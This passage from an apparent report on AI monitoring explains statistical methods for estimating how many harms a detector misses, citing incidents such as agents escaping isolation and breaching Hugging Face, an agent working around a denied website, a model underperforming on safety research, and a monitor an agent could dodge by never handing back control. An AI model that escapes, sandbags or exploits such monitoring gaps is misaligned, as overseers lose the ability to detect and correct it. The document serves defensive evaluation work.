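The choice of reference data also matters. The standard method ranks each new score among all the scores so far, which keeps the bets fair. But *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that scores from after a change join the comparison group and make later ones look typical. If every changed transcript scores above every old one, a bettor with ε = 0.5 starts losing money on average once changed transcripts make up about 68% of the group. A sudden change would probably set off the alarm long before then. A gradual one might not,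 because each small step joins the comparison group before the next arrives.

Comparing every score with a fixed reference set avoids this problem but makes the bets slightly unfair. If the set is unrepresentative by chance, the money could eventually reach 100 even if the traffic hasn't changed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* uses a fixed set and subtracts a penalty to allow for this error. This method is better suited to harms that grow slowly, because the reference set stays the same.

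*WATCH* (2025) combines martingales with weighted p-values to monitor deployed AI systems. The weights can adjust for expected changes in traffic, but if they come from live traffic, they could also adjust for a spreading harm, so the monitor could miss it.

A martingale alarm means only that the scores have changed. A popular new feature could set it off as easily as a new form of cheating, and a harm whose scores look normal would not set it off. Someone has to read the transcripts with the smallest p-values to find out what changed.

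## How can missed harms be measured?

To find out how many harms a detector has missed, a company has to read transcripts that the detector didn't flag. The simplest way is to pick some at random. Random review is the only common method that needs no assumption about how the detector scores harmful transcripts, because the scores don't affect which transcripts are picked.

Suppose a detector leaves 1,000,000 transcripts unflagged, and reviewers read 5,000 of them and find no harm. The earlier bound for a monitor that finds nothing also applies to human reviewers. The company can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 5,000 of the unflagged transcripts are harmful, or at most about 600 in total.

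At ten minutes per transcript, the 5,000 readings take more than 800 hours. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of readings, so lowering it from 600 to 10 takes about 300,000 readings, or 50,000 hours. The exact figure is nearer 260,000 readings, because reviewers never draw the same transcript twice. Random review is good at ruling out common harms, but ruling out rare ones takes a very large amount of reviewer time.

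### Weighting flagged and unflagged samples

Companies usually review a larger share of flagged transcripts than of unflagged ones. To combine the two samples, they need to weight each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represents.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewed at random | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Found harmful | 50 | 2 |
| Weight of each reviewed transcript | 10 | 200 |
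| Estimated harmful | 500 | 400 |

The detector flagged 500 of an estimated 900 harmful transcripts, so its detection rate is about 56%. Without the weights, the company might report a detection rate of 96%, because 50 of the 52 harmful transcripts it found were flagged.

The estimate of 400 missed harms rests on only two transcripts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,440, so the detection rate could be from 26% to 91%, even if the figure of 500 is exactly right. If the reviewers had found no harm among the 5,000, the company could say the detection rate was at least about 45%.

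Reviewers could concentrate on unflagged transcripts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose they read 4,000 of the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 1,000 of the other 950,000. Each harmful transcript they find then represents 12.5 transcripts in the first group or 950 in the second. This gives a more precise estimate if most missed harms scored just below the threshold. But if the 1,000 low-scoring transcripts contain no harm, up to about 2,850 harmful ones could remain in that group, well above the original bound of 600. A harm that resembles normal work would also be in the low-scoring group.

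The weights work only if every transcript has a known chance of selection, and a transcript that never reaches the monitoring system has no chance. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, they found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors, so a random sample of monitored traffic, whatever its size, would have contained nothing from them.

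### OpenAI's 5% sample

OpenAI uses random selection to check the first screen in the system it described on 29 October 2026. This screen consists of activation probes, which are supervised classifiers trained to detect worrying patterns in a model's activations. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, and sends a random 5% of the activity that passes them to further review. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes this sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

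With a 5% sample, each harmful item that the probes miss has a 95% chance of escaping review. If there were 59 such items and OpenAI selected items independently, the chance that all of them escaped would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If reviewers found none, OpenAI could therefore be about 95% confident that the probes had missed fewer than 59, whether the traffic contained a million items or a billion. The number of reviews would still grow with traffic, reaching 50 million for a billion items.

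OpenAI can review a sample this large because the next reviewer is an AI model. The sample therefore reveals only harms that the probes miss but the AI reviewer detects. If the reviewer detects only half of the harms in the sample, the limit roughly doubles, to about 118. The sample provides no limit on kinds of harm that the reviewer never detects.

The sample also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. Activity from reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and from internal use of its coding agent Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer, so a sample of what the probes pass can't measure what the reviewer misses there. To measure that, OpenAI would need people or a better system to check a random selection of the activity that the reviewer clears. Human checks are harder for customers' traffic, since OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged external cases to its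 own human reviewers.

### What reviewers do not recognise

Human reviewers miss things too, and could easily clear an agent's search of git history, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Arora discusses a similar case in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. An OpenAI agent was summarising public data on medical spending, and when Australia's Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Arora thinks a monitor should treat that as a warning sign, but a reviewer who sees agents work around errors all day might consider it normal persistence. Whether it was acceptable depends on the agent's permissions, which Arora notes many organisations never specify clearly.

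A company can partly make up for this by keeping its random sample. When somebody identifies a new kind of harm, reviewers can reread the same 5,000 transcripts for it. If they find three cases, the company can estimate that there were about 600 in the million, even though the first reading found none. This is much cheaper than searching everything, but it won't identify every affected party. OpenAI has been reviewing vast quantities of data to establish the extent of its agents' breaches, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

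Some harms are invisible in any single transcript. If two transcripts are suspicious only when read together, a random 5% sample has a one in 400 chance (0.05²) of containing both. A company can instead sample whole groups of transcripts, such as all the runs in one project. If it reviews 300 of 10,000 projects chosen at random and finds no harm, it can be 95% confident that at most about 100 of the 10,000 contain harm that its reviewers would recognise. But if each project has 100 transcripts, reviewers must read 30,000 transcripts, and they could still miss harm that spans several projects.

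Reading whole projects might not have revealed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research, because the evidence was a difference in average scores between two versions of the same tasks. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a company would need about 175 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between average scores of 10% and 16% in a standard test. According to the account that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI researchers also found that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%. Detecting the wider gap would take fewer than half as many runs.

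### Planting known failures

A company can measure detection directly by adding known harmful transcripts to ordinary traffic, running the detector at its usual threshold and counting how many of them the detector flags. The transcripts can come from real incidents, from staff who try to make an agent misbehave, or from a language model that writes them on request. OpenAI uses all three sources, but its October description gives no detection rates, according to Diario TI.

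Testing on planted failures is much more efficient than random review, because every test transcript is harmful. If a detector catches 180 of 200, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%. That interval assumes the 200 cases are independent. If the company wrote ten scenarios and produced 20 versions of each, the detector may have caught every version of nine scenarios and none of the tenth. That result should be counted as nine successes out of ten, which widens the interval to 56% to nearly 100%.

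Synthetic transcripts also have to resemble real failures in every way that affects the score. A detector might flag them because a different model wrote them, in which case the test overstates how well the detector finds the harm. Developers should also keep the test cases out of the design process. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its strengthened monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new one.

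Real detections are no substitute for such tests. OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes in September 2026, but a list of such successes necessarily omits the harms that monitors missed.

A good test also includes the steps before and after the detector. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's earlier monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act. A test that fed finished transcripts straight to the monitor would never have revealed this. (OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found.)

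The company can also plant failures among the transcripts that people review. The share that the reviewers recognise can show how far to loosen the bound of 600 missed harms. This correction and the measured detection rate apply only to the kinds of failure that the company planted.

### Leaving out one type of failure

Even an unsupervised detector can depend on known harms, because developers may use them to choose the embedding, the reference data or the instructions for a summariser. A test on the same harms then gives too favourable a result. To imitate an unknown harm, the developer can hide one type of failure at a time:

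1. Remove every example of the chosen type from the data used to design the detector.
2. Make all the design choices again using only the other types.
3. Fix the threshold, then measure how many examples of the hidden type the detector catches.
4. Repeat for each type.

Suppose a detector catches 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 5% of cases across five hidden types of harm. The average is 66%, but the detector could catch far fewer cases of an unknown type, because that type could resemble the one it almost always misses.

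If the company assumed that the unknown type of harm was exchangeable with the five known types, it could apply the rank argument for conformal p-values. There would then be at most a one in six chance that the unknown type's detection rate was lower than the rates of all five known types. The company would need 19 known types to reduce that chance to one in 20. But the assumption is doubtful, because people tend to discover the harms that look odd.

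The hidden types of failure also have to be substantially different from the ones the developer keeps. If a developer hides examples of agents copying answers from git history but keeps examples of agents copying them from a cached file, the detector is still built using examples of much the same behaviour. Grouping failures by cause would make the test harder and more informative.

### Overlap between two detectors

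Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. The same method can estimate the number of harmful transcripts from the overlap between two detectors. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 harmful transcripts flagged by the first detector and 30 flagged by the second, with 20 in both groups. The second detector caught 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If it also catches half of all harms, its 30 must be half of the total, which is therefore 60. In general,

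N = n₁n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each detector found and m is the number that both found. Together, the two detectors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different harmful transcripts, so the estimate implies that both missed ten.

The calculation assumes that the detectors catch harms independently, meaning that neither is more likely to catch a harm that the other has caught. Suppose there are 200 harmful transcripts, of which 60 are conspicuous. One detector catches two thirds of these and the other independently catches half, which gives the same counts of 40, 30 and 20. The other 140 transcripts look normal to both detectors. The estimate is still 60, and no one could tell from the three counts that the other 140 exist.

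Detectors that miss the same cases therefore make the estimated total too low. Such shared misses are likely, because different scores agreed closely in the tests on activations. The estimate can also be too high. If one detector mainly finds loops and the other mainly finds stolen data, they may have only five harms in common, which raises the estimate to 240.

Comparing one monitor with another raises the same problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to find misuse of Claude. After each reply, Claude is given a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

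The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, and would equal the detection rate for all harmful conversations only if that classifier's flags were accurate and representative. If its flags are all correct but cover only half of the harmful conversations, self-assessment could catch from 39% to 89% of the total, depending on how many of the other half it catches. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so a comparison with existing monitors can leave out harms that a new monitor catches as well as harms that it misses.

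A company can ensure independence by replacing the second detector with a random sample of all its traffic. If reviewers find 30 harmful transcripts in the sample and the first detector had flagged 20 of them, its estimated detection rate is 67%. Random selection doesn't favour harms that the detector catches, although reviewers may still recognise those harms more easily.

### Costs and assumptions

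The table compares the methods, with costs for random review based on a million unflagged transcripts and ten minutes per reading.

| Method | Main cost | Main assumption | What it can bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of single transcripts | 800 hours for a bound of 600 missed harms, 50,000 for a bound of 10 | Reviewers recognise the harm, and the logs are complete | Missed harms of any kind that show in one transcript |
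| Random review of whole groups | Many readings per group | The harm shows within the chosen groups | The number of groups that contain recognisable harm |
| Planted failures | Making realistic, varied examples | Planted failures resemble real ones | The miss rate for the planted types |
| Leaving out one type | Labelled examples of many types, and a new design for each | The types are properly different | The miss rate for each hidden type; for unknown types, only if they resemble the known ones |
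| Overlap of two detectors | A second detector, and review of both sets of flags | The detectors catch harms independently | The total number of harms, but only if the assumption holds |
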